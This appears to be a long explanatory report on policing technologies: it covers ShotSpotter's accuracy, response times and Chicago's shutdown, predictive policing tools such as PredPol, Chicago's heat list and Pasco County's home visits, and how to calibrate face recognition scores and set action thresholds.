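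A city could narrow its estimate of precision by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, with a daylight search for casings and a check of nearby cameras. The routine response is a poor substitute, since officers in Durham typically spent about ten minutes at the scene.

### Faster arrivals and slower ones

ShotSpotter usually brings officers to gunfire sooner. In Durham, the median time from notification to arrival fell by 130 seconds in the pilot area and by 56 seconds in the rest of the city, where police had also raised the priority of gunfire calls. Cook and Soliman attribute the 74-second difference to ShotSpotter. The gain was larger for slow responses, at 3.6 minutes for the 90th percentile.

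SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* lists studies with similar results elsewhere. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. Police in Camden, New Jersey, reached gunshot victims in 3.7 minutes when there was an alert and 5.4 minutes when there wasn't. The results in Milwaukee were mixed.

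Officers answering an alert cannot answer other calls, however. Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, concluded that answering about 70 alerts a day in Chicago delayed the response to other emergencies. Tech Policy Press' *Will Chicago Learn From Its Past Mistakes With ShotSpotter?* puts the delay at one minute in sending officers and nearly two in their arrival. Cook and Soliman say they do not endorse those findings. In Durham, alerts added only 2.3 responses a day, which raised the number of calls at the alerts' priority level by about 2 percent citywide.

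Chicago provided another test when it switched the system off in September 2024. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a website the UChicago Justice Project published in May 2026, compares response times to the most urgent calls other than gunfire in the six months before and after. Response times fell by 4.2 minutes in police beats that had lost their microphones, roughly twice the improvement in other beats. The project suggests that officers were free to answer those calls because they no longer had to respond to alerts.

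SoundThinking's reply makes several good points. Response times also improved where nothing had changed, so at most about two of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The months before the shutdown were mostly summer and the months after it mostly winter, when there is less crime. The beats with microphones also had the most gun violence, so the beats without them are a poor comparison. The company also objects that the analysis leaves out calls about gunshots, a criticism discussed in The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026). That omission matters less for the project's main claim, which concerns other emergencies, but it means the website cannot show whether help now takes longer to reach gunshot victims.

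SoundThinking also argues that a comparison of the same months in different years would have shown almost no effect. The website includes such a comparison, for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in the former ShotSpotter beats and 1.10 minutes in the others. Comparing the same months removes most of the seasonal problem and leaves a difference of about 1.3 minutes, close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares estimated. But it doesn't make the two groups of beats comparable, and the website gives no measure of statistical uncertainty.

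It is also unclear from the crime figures whether the shutdown was harmless. Homicides fell by 32 percent in the former ShotSpotter beats between the same periods, but they also fell by 34 percent in beats that police had marked as hotspots, and the city had expanded its violence prevention programmes. Given the fall, the shutdown is unlikely to have caused a large rise in killings, but the figures cannot rule out that some people died who would have lived if officers had found them sooner.

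### Whether alerts save lives

Supporters' best argument for ShotSpotter is that it helps victims survive. A gunshot victim can bleed to death in minutes, and Chicago officers carry tourniquets and know how to use them. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), published shortly before the shutdown, analysed death rates among shooting victims. According to an opinion piece in the Star Tribune, it compared shootings close to the boundary between police districts with and without ShotSpotter, where the neighbourhoods should be alike. Once the system was running, the death rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with microphones, against an overall rate of 17 percent. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered areas in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved a year.

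A larger analysis has since produced a smaller estimate. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, describes a November 2026 working paper that used the same kind of comparison on more than 41,000 shooting victims between 2010 and 2024. The researchers estimated that ShotSpotter prevented about 49 deaths a year, but the difference could have arisen by chance. They calculated that conventional statistical tests would need about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the question.

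They argue that a city can't wait that long and should weigh the probable benefits against the cost. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so saving one life a year would justify the expense. They estimate a 70 to 99.6 percent chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter didn't cause additional shootings.

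This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but comparing one life with the contract price leaves out the officers' time, delays to other callers and the harm from mistaken stops. If slower responses to other emergencies cause deaths, those deaths count against any lives the alerts save.

An alert could help by getting officers to a victim sooner. In July 2023, the first alert of a shooting in Durham came 47 seconds before the first 911 call. Officers reached the victim, a man with life-threatening injuries, less than four minutes after the shooting and stopped the bleeding. Cook and Soliman judge it plausible that those 47 seconds saved his life. It was the only such case among the 26 shootings with victims that the system detected.

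### Arrests and stops

Alerts lead police to some evidence they would otherwise miss. In Durham, police learned of 73 confirmed shootings only through ShotSpotter, and they collected evidence at 71 of them. They made arrests in seven of these cases, and in six the arrest was connected with the shooting. But when a resident had also called, Cook and Soliman found no sign that the alert made police more likely to make an arrest, interview a witness or recover evidence, even though officers arrived sooner.

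Evidence that the system reduces violence is mixed. The Chicago Inspector General cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, and a study of St. Louis that found no significant reduction in crime. SoundThinking cites a study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in which serious assaults and homicides fell by 24 percent in the covered area. Eric Piza, a criminologist who led federally funded evaluations in Chicago and Kansas City, concluded in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the evidence supported Chicago's decision to cancel the system.

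A gunshot alert gives police a location but doesn't identify the shooter. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers meet five people when they arrive, that half of all alerts are real, and that the shooter is still among the people there in half of those cases. Each person then has, on average, a 5 percent chance of being the shooter. A better microphone could at most double that chance, by eliminating false alerts. Only evidence about a particular person, such as a witness's description or a visible weapon, would raise it much further.

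Chicago police recorded at least one stop in connection with 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, or 2.1 percent. The Inspector General searched the written reports of other stops and found 1,366 that mentioned the system. Many referred to how often alerts occurred in the area rather than to a particular alert. Vice's *Police Are Using Gunshot Detection Tech to Justify Stop and Frisks* quotes the Inspector General's finding that some officers gave this frequency as part of their reasonable suspicion and others gave it as a reason to pat people down.

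That practice turns unconfirmed alerts into evidence against whoever lives nearby. A district with many false alerts would look as dangerous as one with many shootings, and a resident could do nothing to appear less suspicious. In Chicago, the microphones covered only neighbourhoods on the South and West Sides, where most residents are Black or Latino. City Journal replies that these areas also have the most gun violence, and cites Piza's finding that the system did not add to existing racial disparities in stops and arrests.

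Durham's police tried to prevent such stops with an order that officers "shall not detain or arrest based solely on a ShotSpotter notification". The department received no complaints about its responses during the pilot, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence about either stops or alerts.

### A shot fired at a boy in Chicago

On 25 January 2024, Chicago police officers were responding to a ShotSpotter alert when one of them fired at a boy who had been setting off fireworks. The shot missed him. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability, which investigates shootings by the city's officers, said the officers had heard a loud noise before the shot. Its preliminary inquiry found that nobody had used a gun against them, and police recovered no gun.

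Fireworks are among the sounds that people and software most easily mistake for gunfire. An officer who already expects a gunman may take a second bang as proof, although fireworks could explain both. Because the two sounds are not independent evidence, the second should raise the odds of a gunman much less than a witness's report of seeing a gun would. One case cannot show how often this happens, and what dispatchers tell officers on the way also affects the decision to shoot. But the case does show a harm that a count of "unfounded" alerts omits, because many responses that turn up no crime still bring armed officers face to face with somebody.

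### Court rulings on stops after an alert

The leading American ruling is *United States v. Rickmon*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2020. Early one morning in 2018, an officer in Peoria, Illinois, drove towards the site of two ShotSpotter alerts and stopped the only car he saw leaving the street. A passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a gunshot wound, and police found a handgun in the car. Rickmon argued that the officer had no reason to suspect that particular car.

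The court upheld the stop by two votes to one. It likened ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and considered the alerts along with everything else the officer knew. Residents had called 911, the crime was dangerous, and he had met the car near the scene within minutes, when traffic was light. The majority doubted that a single alert would be enough without such facts. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because nothing the officer knew before the stop pointed to that car or the people in it.

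In *United States v. Jones* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, also upheld a stop made soon after an alert. Officers had found the man near the reported location with almost nobody else around.

In both cases the circumstances left only one car or one man to suspect. In the hypothetical street above, having one person there instead of five would raise the chance from 5 percent to 25. The reasoning would not easily apply to a busy street on a summer evening, and it does not support a stop based on how many alerts an area usually has. Neither court required the police to show what share of alerts are correct. As long as courts don't require this, a department has little legal incentive to find out.

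### Chicago and Detroit in 2026

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, ended the city's ShotSpotter contract on 22 September 2024, against the wishes of most of the city council. Supporters of the system have since collected cases in which they believe it would have helped. *17-minute search for shooting victim renews questions about mayor's ShotSpotter decision* (Hecke, 2026) describes one from August 2026. A woman reported gunfire but gave only a rough location, and the wounded man's call cut off before he could give an address. Officers found him on a porch 17 minutes after the woman's call. Hecke's news site has listed 93 shootings, including this one, in which help seemed to come late because nobody called or callers were vague.

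Hecke notes that 60 percent of those victims died, compared with about 21 percent of everyone shot in Chicago in 2026. That gap doesn't measure the effect of losing the microphones, because the list consists of people nobody found quickly, including a woman who had been dead for at least a day, and people who die at once cannot call for help. Still, the list shows that some victims lie wounded without a useful call to 911, and an accurate alert is most valuable to them.

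In a September 2026 poll of 1,108 Chicago adults, 69 percent thought gunshot detection would probably speed up the police response, but 59 percent expected it to send officers to places where nobody had fired a gun, and 52 percent expected more unjustified arrests. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that Black and Latino residents were more supportive than white residents and less worried about the drawbacks. In a referendum on 3 November, nearly 72 percent of voters backed a replacement system.

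Chicago had planned to begin testing one company's system in six police districts by that day. It halted the plan after council members objected, and its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, said the pilot would instead compare products from several companies. She gave no definite start date. Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on 18 November the council gave her 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay.

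In a May briefing, the University of Michigan Ford School (2026) argued that the money Detroit spends on ShotSpotter would do more good in community violence prevention. The city council narrowly renewed the contract on 30 June (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*).

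## Deciding whether a crime forecast should direct officers at people

Unlike a gunshot alert, which is about a sound that has already occurred, a crime forecast is about something that may never happen, so one quiet night can't prove it wrong. Testing such forecasts requires collecting thousands of them and counting how many came true.

The cleanest test of a crime forecast uses predictions that nobody acted on, because police action can distort the measured accuracy. A correct forecast looks wrong if a patrol scares off the burglar, and a worthless one looks right if officers find a crime only because the forecast sent them to that street.

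### Forecasting places

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known American software for forecasting where crime will occur. Its published method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. The inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. The output is a list of boxes, each about 500 feet square, for officers to patrol during a shift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for each area:

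crime rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary adds 0.02 to the rate, tripling it to 0.03. Half of the increase is gone after a week, and nearly all of it after a month. The box may top the day's list at the tripled rate, but it would still have no burglary on about 97 of every 100 days at that rate.

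Plainfield, New Jersey, offers an unusually clean test of crime forecasts, because its police bought them and hardly used them. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the city's crime reports with 23,631 forecasts from 2018, none of which coincided with a patrol. A forecast counted as right if a crime of the predicted type happened inside the box marked on the map during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. The journalists enlarged the boxes slightly to give the software the benefit of the doubt. Of 5,722 forecasts of a robbery or serious assault, 32 (0.6 percent) were right, as were 0.1 percent of burglary forecasts. The forecasts correctly predicted 20 of the 139 robberies and serious assaults, and eight of the 116 burglaries.

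Those percentages are hard to interpret without the base rate. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 470 of the enlarged boxes. In a random box on a random half-day, the chance of a reported robbery or serious assault was about 0.05 percent. By this rough calculation, the software was about ten times better than chance at predicting robbery and assault, and two or three times better at predicting burglary. The Markup judged it slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery.

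But beating chance doesn't show that a forecast is useful to officers, who usually know where robberies cluster. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

A trial in Los Angeles compared crime forecasting software with police analysts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the original results, and some of the researchers had developed the software. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The maps were randomly assigned to show boxes chosen by either the software or an analyst, and the officers did not know which.

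With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent on days when patrols followed the software's forecasts and by 3.5 percent on days when they followed the analysts'. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between the two significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler say in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the software doubled the amount of crime prevented, but later acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that it did better than the analysts. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4 percent as a significant gain over the analysts.

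*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes another field experiment, in which forecasts of high-risk blocks did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hotspot maps. Patrolling the right blocks may well prevent some thefts, but it is unproven that a police force needs forecasting software to choose them.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago police tried to forecast which people would be caught up in gun violence. Their Strategic Subject List, known as the "heat list", used a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. For each person with an arrest record, the first version counted how many people arrested with him later became homicide victims. It also counted victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of his fellow arrestees. The model gave recent links more weight and used the two counts to estimate how many times more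 likely he was than the general public to become a homicide victim. Police reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list in March 2013.

The score measured how much danger a person was in. District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do with them, and mostly told officers to contact the people named.

Saunders and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, found that three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on the list. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is a rate of 0.7 percent, which is far above the city's average but only about twice the rate among the 17,754 other people with at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. If the listed people had died at that lower rate, chance would still have produced three or more deaths about one time in five.

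Being on the list did not appear to protect people. They were about as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide as similar people who were not on it. Monthly homicides in the city fell after the list appeared, but the researchers found similar falls when they reran the analysis with invented start dates up to six months earlier.

The list did bring people more police attention. Listed people were 39 percent more likely than a matched comparison group to have any recorded contact with police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The second figure is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. But police arrested only 2 percent of listed people for a shooting that year, so being on the list was weak grounds for suspecting someone.

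Later versions used more information, including how often someone had been shot and any weapons arrests, according to Upturn, a research group. The model's developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, officers who look for suspects on the list raise its apparent accuracy.

In 2013 a police commander went to the South Side home of Robert McDaniel, who was on the list, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was 22, had no violent criminal record and had had no recent contact with police, according to Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*. Open Casebook's *Chicago PD Predictive Policing* recounts that police told him he was at higher risk than 99.9 percent of Chicagoans. That figure is a ranking, and a person can rank that high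 even when the risk itself is low. More than 99 percent of the people on the first list survived the year.

The visits apparently made neighbours think McDaniel was an informer, and attackers later shot him twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* blames the list, although we can't tell from one case whether he would have been safe without it. If forecasts are judged by how many come true, his would count as a success even if the visits had put him in danger.

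### House visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went to people's homes because they were on a list, as the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* described in 2020. A computer gave people points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. It also raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and chose about 100 "prolific offenders". The analysts also helped pick other targets.

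Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in five years. The programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went at least 21 times in about four months to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. A former deputy said that if families wouldn't cooperate, officers looked for overgrown grass or faded mailbox numbers and issued citations. Unpaid fines could lead to an arrest, which would add points to a person's score.

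The sheriff's office replied that objective data reduced bias and that burglaries and thefts had fallen. The newspaper found no sign that the programme disproportionately targeted people by race. But it also found that property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

In December 2024, shortly before a trial, the office settled a lawsuit brought by affected residents. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the residents' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, the office admitted that its checks had exceeded officers' right to knock on a door, interfered with family relationships and violated due process, and it promised never to resume the programme. The settlement cost $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. A settlement binds only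 the parties, so it did not make similar programmes unlawful elsewhere.

### How patrols feed the next forecast

In this invented example, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and officers find a crime on one patrol in ten in either district. Police have patrolled A more in the past, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in B. The software now has 1,000 patrols to assign.

For example, software might assign 1,000 patrols between district A, which has 60 recorded crimes, and district B, which has 40. In both districts, officers find one crime for every ten patrols. If the software divides the patrols in proportion to the records, A gets 600 and B gets 400, so officers find 60 more crimes in A and 40 more in B. The records still suggest that A has 60 percent of the crime, and there are now twice as many of them. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with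 more recorded crime, A gains 100 records and B gains none.

| How the software uses the records | New records in A | New records in B | A's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Every patrol to the top district | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Patrols in proportion, with corrected records | 24 | 24 | 57% |

Ensign and colleagues modelled how crime records direct patrols between two districts. They treated each recorded crime as a ball in an urn, with one colour for each district. Every day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and an officer visits the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. When the two districts have equal crime, each one's final share of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a district's final share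 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

If crime differs even slightly between the two districts, the process eventually sends practically every patrol to the one with more crime. This happens even when officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other.

Their remedy is to discard some records of the crimes officers find, and a larger share where officers go more often. In the example, the police would keep 40 percent of the new records from A and 60 percent of those from B, leaving 24 from each. As this continued, the records would move towards an even split. The correction changes only the data, so a police force could apply it without access to the software's code. But it assumes that officers find crime equally easily in both places. If they search more people in A, the records will still overstate crime there.

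Lum and Isaac tested the feedback loop with drug crime records from Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived and found them spread fairly evenly across the city. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that extra patrols led officers to record 20 percent more crime in the targeted places, the forecasts became steadily more concentrated there.

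### Forecasts based on victims' reports

PredPol's defenders reply that it did not forecast drug crime. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves, regardless of where police patrol. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any feedback loop in such data leads officers towards places where residents are asking for help.

The urn model gives this reply considerable support. If residents' reports reflect true crime rates and count as much as the crimes officers find, patrols settle at an even split in the example with equal crime. Under the same assumptions, with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the second district gets 53.6 percent of patrols instead of nearly all of them, compared with a fair share of 52.4 percent. The distortion is larger when crime rates differ more. For one pair of Oakland neighbourhoods that Ensign and colleagues simulated, their formula gives the neighbourhood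 with more crime about 66 percent of patrols, when its share of the crime is 61 percent.

But residents don't all report crime at the same rate. If victims in district A report half of burglaries and those in B only a quarter, A will get twice as many patrols for the same amount of crime, even without a feedback loop. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum argues that replacing arrests with crime reports does not remove the problem because of such differences. The Markup cites government figures showing that only 41 percent of violent crime victims went to the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims.

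Police records may also mix incidents reported by patrol officers with those reported by the public. Plainfield's records did not show which were which, and one category included ShotSpotter alerts. ShotSpotter can mistake fireworks for gunfire, so a city that trains forecasts on such records could send patrols to a street because its residents let off fireworks.

The company also argued that its software could not discriminate because it used no data on race, but location can carry much of the same information. An earlier investigation by The Markup (2021) found that, across 38 jurisdictions, the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents.

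In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of people arrested on days when officers followed the software's forecasts and days when they followed the analysts'. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the software's days, but recorded crime also doubled or nearly doubled, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. This is evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts, but it doesn't show whether both were biased. The study also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

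The direction of the bias can also vary by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing using records from Baltimore. Forecasts and simpler hotspot maps both produced feedback loops, and patrols mostly concentrated in white neighbourhoods. PredPol's method amplified bias faster than the maps but was fairer and more accurate on average.

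### Services, patrol or confrontation

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what the police do with it. Offering help to someone who turns out not to need it wastes some money, but as Saunders and colleagues point out, false positives matter far more when the response is invasive.

Newark, New Jersey, used a forecast mostly to guide services. An analysis there found that many serious assaults happened around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Lighting a vacant lot does no harm if the forecast was wrong. Forecasts can guide services for people at high risk in the same way, but McDaniel's experience is a reason to have someone other than police offer them.

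Patrols are harder to judge. Driving through a forecast area may deter a thief, and Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast. They also acknowledge that officers who know they are in a forecast area may treat the people there with more suspicion. A force that uses forecasts for patrol should therefore record which crimes officers found themselves, correct for them, and check that the software forecasts better than the force's own analysts. If it can't do this, it has little basis for claiming that the software helps.

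A forecast is far too weak to justify confronting someone. Suppose 200 people pass through one of Plainfield's robbery boxes during a shift, and one of them is the robber if a robbery occurs. With a 0.6 percent chance of a robbery, the chance that any given passer-by is the robber is about 1 in 33,000. Forecasts about individuals are also inadequate, because reasonable suspicion depends on facts such as what someone is doing when an officer meets him, and even a correct estimate of his risk over the coming year doesn't show that. The officer should need the same grounds for a stop as without the forecast.

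Courts have had few chances to enforce such a rule. The Markup asked 37 other police departments for an example of an arrest that resulted directly from a Geolitica forecast, and none could give one. Representatives of national associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors could not recall a trial that began with such an arrest. Forecasts may rarely lead to arrests, or officers may not mention the forecasts in their reports.

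### The European ban, and practice in Britain and America

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover software that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

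The ban covers predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a European force with a programme like Pasco County's, where analysts chose the final names by hand, might claim that it did not rely on profiling alone. A list like Chicago's first one, which predicted who would become a victim, also fits the wording poorly. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of places, because it concerns predictions about individuals.

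The ban does not apply to police in Britain. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites West Midlands Police's knife-crime prediction model as a deployed example of hotspot forecasting. The paper groups hotspot forecasts with systems that recommend stops and searches, although a stop interferes with a person far more than a passing patrol does.

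The United States has no equivalent federal ban, so cities and sheriffs have mostly made their own choices. Chicago ended its list of people in 2019 but kept forecasting where crime would occur. The Markup reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023 and that its customers would move to patrol-planning software from SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. It had bought another forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018.

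## Setting thresholds and stating confidence

An alert is good enough to act on if it is at least as likely to be right as the planned police action requires. Newark could use a weak forecast to choose which vacant lots to light, but no officer could justify stopping somebody based on it.

### Testing whether stated confidence is right

Some systems attach a percentage to each alert. The percentages are calibrated if, for every value p:

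share of alerts that are right, among those labelled p = p

To test this, a police department needs a record of outcomes. It sorts past alerts into groups by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of alerts that were right. These results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Average in group | Alerts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 60% | 200 | 84 | 42% |
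| 70–89% | 80% | 150 | 84 | 56% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 100 | 71 | 71% |

This system is overconfident in every group, but alerts with higher stated confidence are right more often. The department could therefore correct the labels without changing the software, by showing 71 percent for every alert in the top group.

The test is unreliable if the groups are small. If the middle group held only ten alerts, a perfectly calibrated system would get six or fewer right about one time in eight. Unknown outcomes are a bigger problem, because officers never learn whether most unconfirmed gunshot alerts were real, and a test that left those alerts out would consist mostly of correct alerts.

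A calibrated system can still be useless. In the invented search of a million faces for a shop robber, 35 percent of matches are right, so software that labelled every match "35 percent" would be perfectly calibrated. The labels would not help the detective tell a right match from a wrong one.

### Why a score of 98 is not a 98 percent chance

A face search may return a candidate with a similarity score of 98 out of 100, but the maker chooses the scale. If the maker squared every score, treating 98 as 0.98, that candidate's score would drop to 96, but the order of the candidates and the strength of the evidence against each would stay the same. By the police force's count, more than 99 percent of alerts from London's live cameras identify the right person. The cameras use a threshold of 0.64, so anyone who read that as a 64 percent chance of a correct match would expect far more mistakes.

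Even an accurate probability that two photographs show the same man would not be the probability that he is guilty, because the man photographed in the shop may have been just a customer.

A maker can convert scores into likelihood ratios by testing the software on pairs of photographs whose identity it knows, but these tests cannot establish the chance that a match is right. In the invented robbery, the ratio for a match is 900,000 whichever gallery the detective searches, but the chance that the match is right is 35 percent with the larger gallery and 68 percent with the smaller. With a poor still, the ratio falls to 60,000, and the chance that a match in the larger gallery is right falls to 3 percent. The maker cannot honestly print a percentage on the result because it doesn't know which gallery the detective will search, how blurred the still will be or how likely the robber is to be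 in the gallery.

Forensic scientists divide the work in the same way. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) assigns the likelihood ratio to the expert and the odds before that evidence to the judge or jury. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) reports that many scholars think experts should not state the final probability, because experts usually don't know the other evidence in a case.

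A system that outputs only yes or no also has a likelihood ratio. In the hypothetical plate camera example, it is 45. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) shows how to compute this ratio from performance studies.

### Calibrating face scores for casework

In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested this kind of calibration at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. He argues that a likelihood ratio should be right in the case at hand, not just on average.

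His method, logistic regression, fits a straight line to scores from pairs whose identity is known:

log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

If the line has a = −4 and b = 10, a score of 0.4 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, and a score of 0.7 gives a ratio of 1,000. The method caps the ratios at both ends, where there are too few test pairs to support extreme values.

Geradts generated 4,991 artificial people of 18 ancestries to get enough test pairs for every group, and rendered each one as passport photographs, street scenes, degraded security stills and simulated video. He ran eight face recognition systems on these images, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. Results hardly differed between groups on passport photographs. On stills and video, the systems almost never falsely matched European faces, but their false match rates for people of South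 Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry were two to three times the average.

Using a single calibration for everyone therefore made the ratio about twice too high for Indonesian faces and 2.6 times too low for Northern European ones, relative to the average group. If errors of that size affected the detective's 35 percent match, the real chance would be about 20 percent for an Indonesian man and 58 percent for a Northern European one. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal these errors, because it averages over the groups.

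The size of these errors is uncertain, because image generators make people in some groups look more alike than they are. With a second generator, the gap was roughly half as large. But the errors were in the same direction on photographs of real people. On one set of small, cropped images, the ratios were too high for Indian faces and too low for white faces, and the gap was six- to fifteenfold, depending on the software. On a set of cleaner images, the gap was about twofold.

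The remedies did not work well. Calibrating each group separately did not make the ratios more accurate overall, and it would require an examiner to establish the suspect's ancestry before weighing the evidence. Taking image quality into account made one system's ratios much more accurate on video but left the gap between groups unchanged. Newer software wasn't fairer either, since the system with the best results on stills had the largest gap on video.

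Another remedy adjusts each score by how strongly the same face resembles a panel of 600 other people. One version, which used only the 100 panel members who most resembled the face, halved the gap on artificial video. But when Geradts applied it to real surveillance images with a calibration learned from artificial stills, 4 to 7 percent of pairs of different people received a ratio above 1, which counts as evidence that they were the same person. A simpler version that used the whole panel gave misleading results for only 0.5 percent of pairs, no worse than a calibration learned from the real images. The real images showed only 130 people, most of them Croatian, so a police laboratory elsewhere would have to repeat the test on its own cameras.

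A calibration test can also miss the hardest images. At its default setting, the commercial system failed to find a face in 22 percent of the images, mostly small faces in stills and video. A laboratory that tested only the remaining images would learn little about the cases where mistakes are most likely. *Prioritising quality* found that incorrect matches were particularly associated with images that raters judged completely insufficient for comparing facial features, so it is sensible for a system to give those images no score.

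### How probable is probable enough

Suppose that an alert is right with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is right and C the cost of acting if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (B + C)

The costs and benefits below are invented, in arbitrary units:

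| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Benefit if right (B) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the video | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Send an officer to observe | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Confront with guns drawn | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |

The detective's 35 percent match justifies reviewing the video and sending an officer to observe the man, but not confronting him with guns drawn. No single threshold can serve all three actions. If police drew their guns on every alert above 0.2 percent, nearly all the people they confronted could be innocent. Ignoring every alert below 75 percent would make them miss many that were worth reviewing.

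The rule also shows how much more evidence is needed. A probability above 75 percent requires odds better than 3 to 1, but the match brings them only to 0.54 to 1. Independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about six would raise the odds to about that level.

Weighing false alerts against missed ones requires a judgement about what police may do to innocent people, and a software company has no special authority to make that judgement. A department that leaves the threshold at the company's default accepts the company's trade-off, often without knowing what it is.

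Suffolk Police normally keep the threshold for live face recognition at 0.55 or above but might lower it while searching for suspects after a terrorist attack, according to PoliticsHome. The rule partly supports lowering it, because finding the attackers matters more than finding an ordinary suspect. But officers looking for terrorists are also more likely to approach with guns, so a false alert is also more dangerous.

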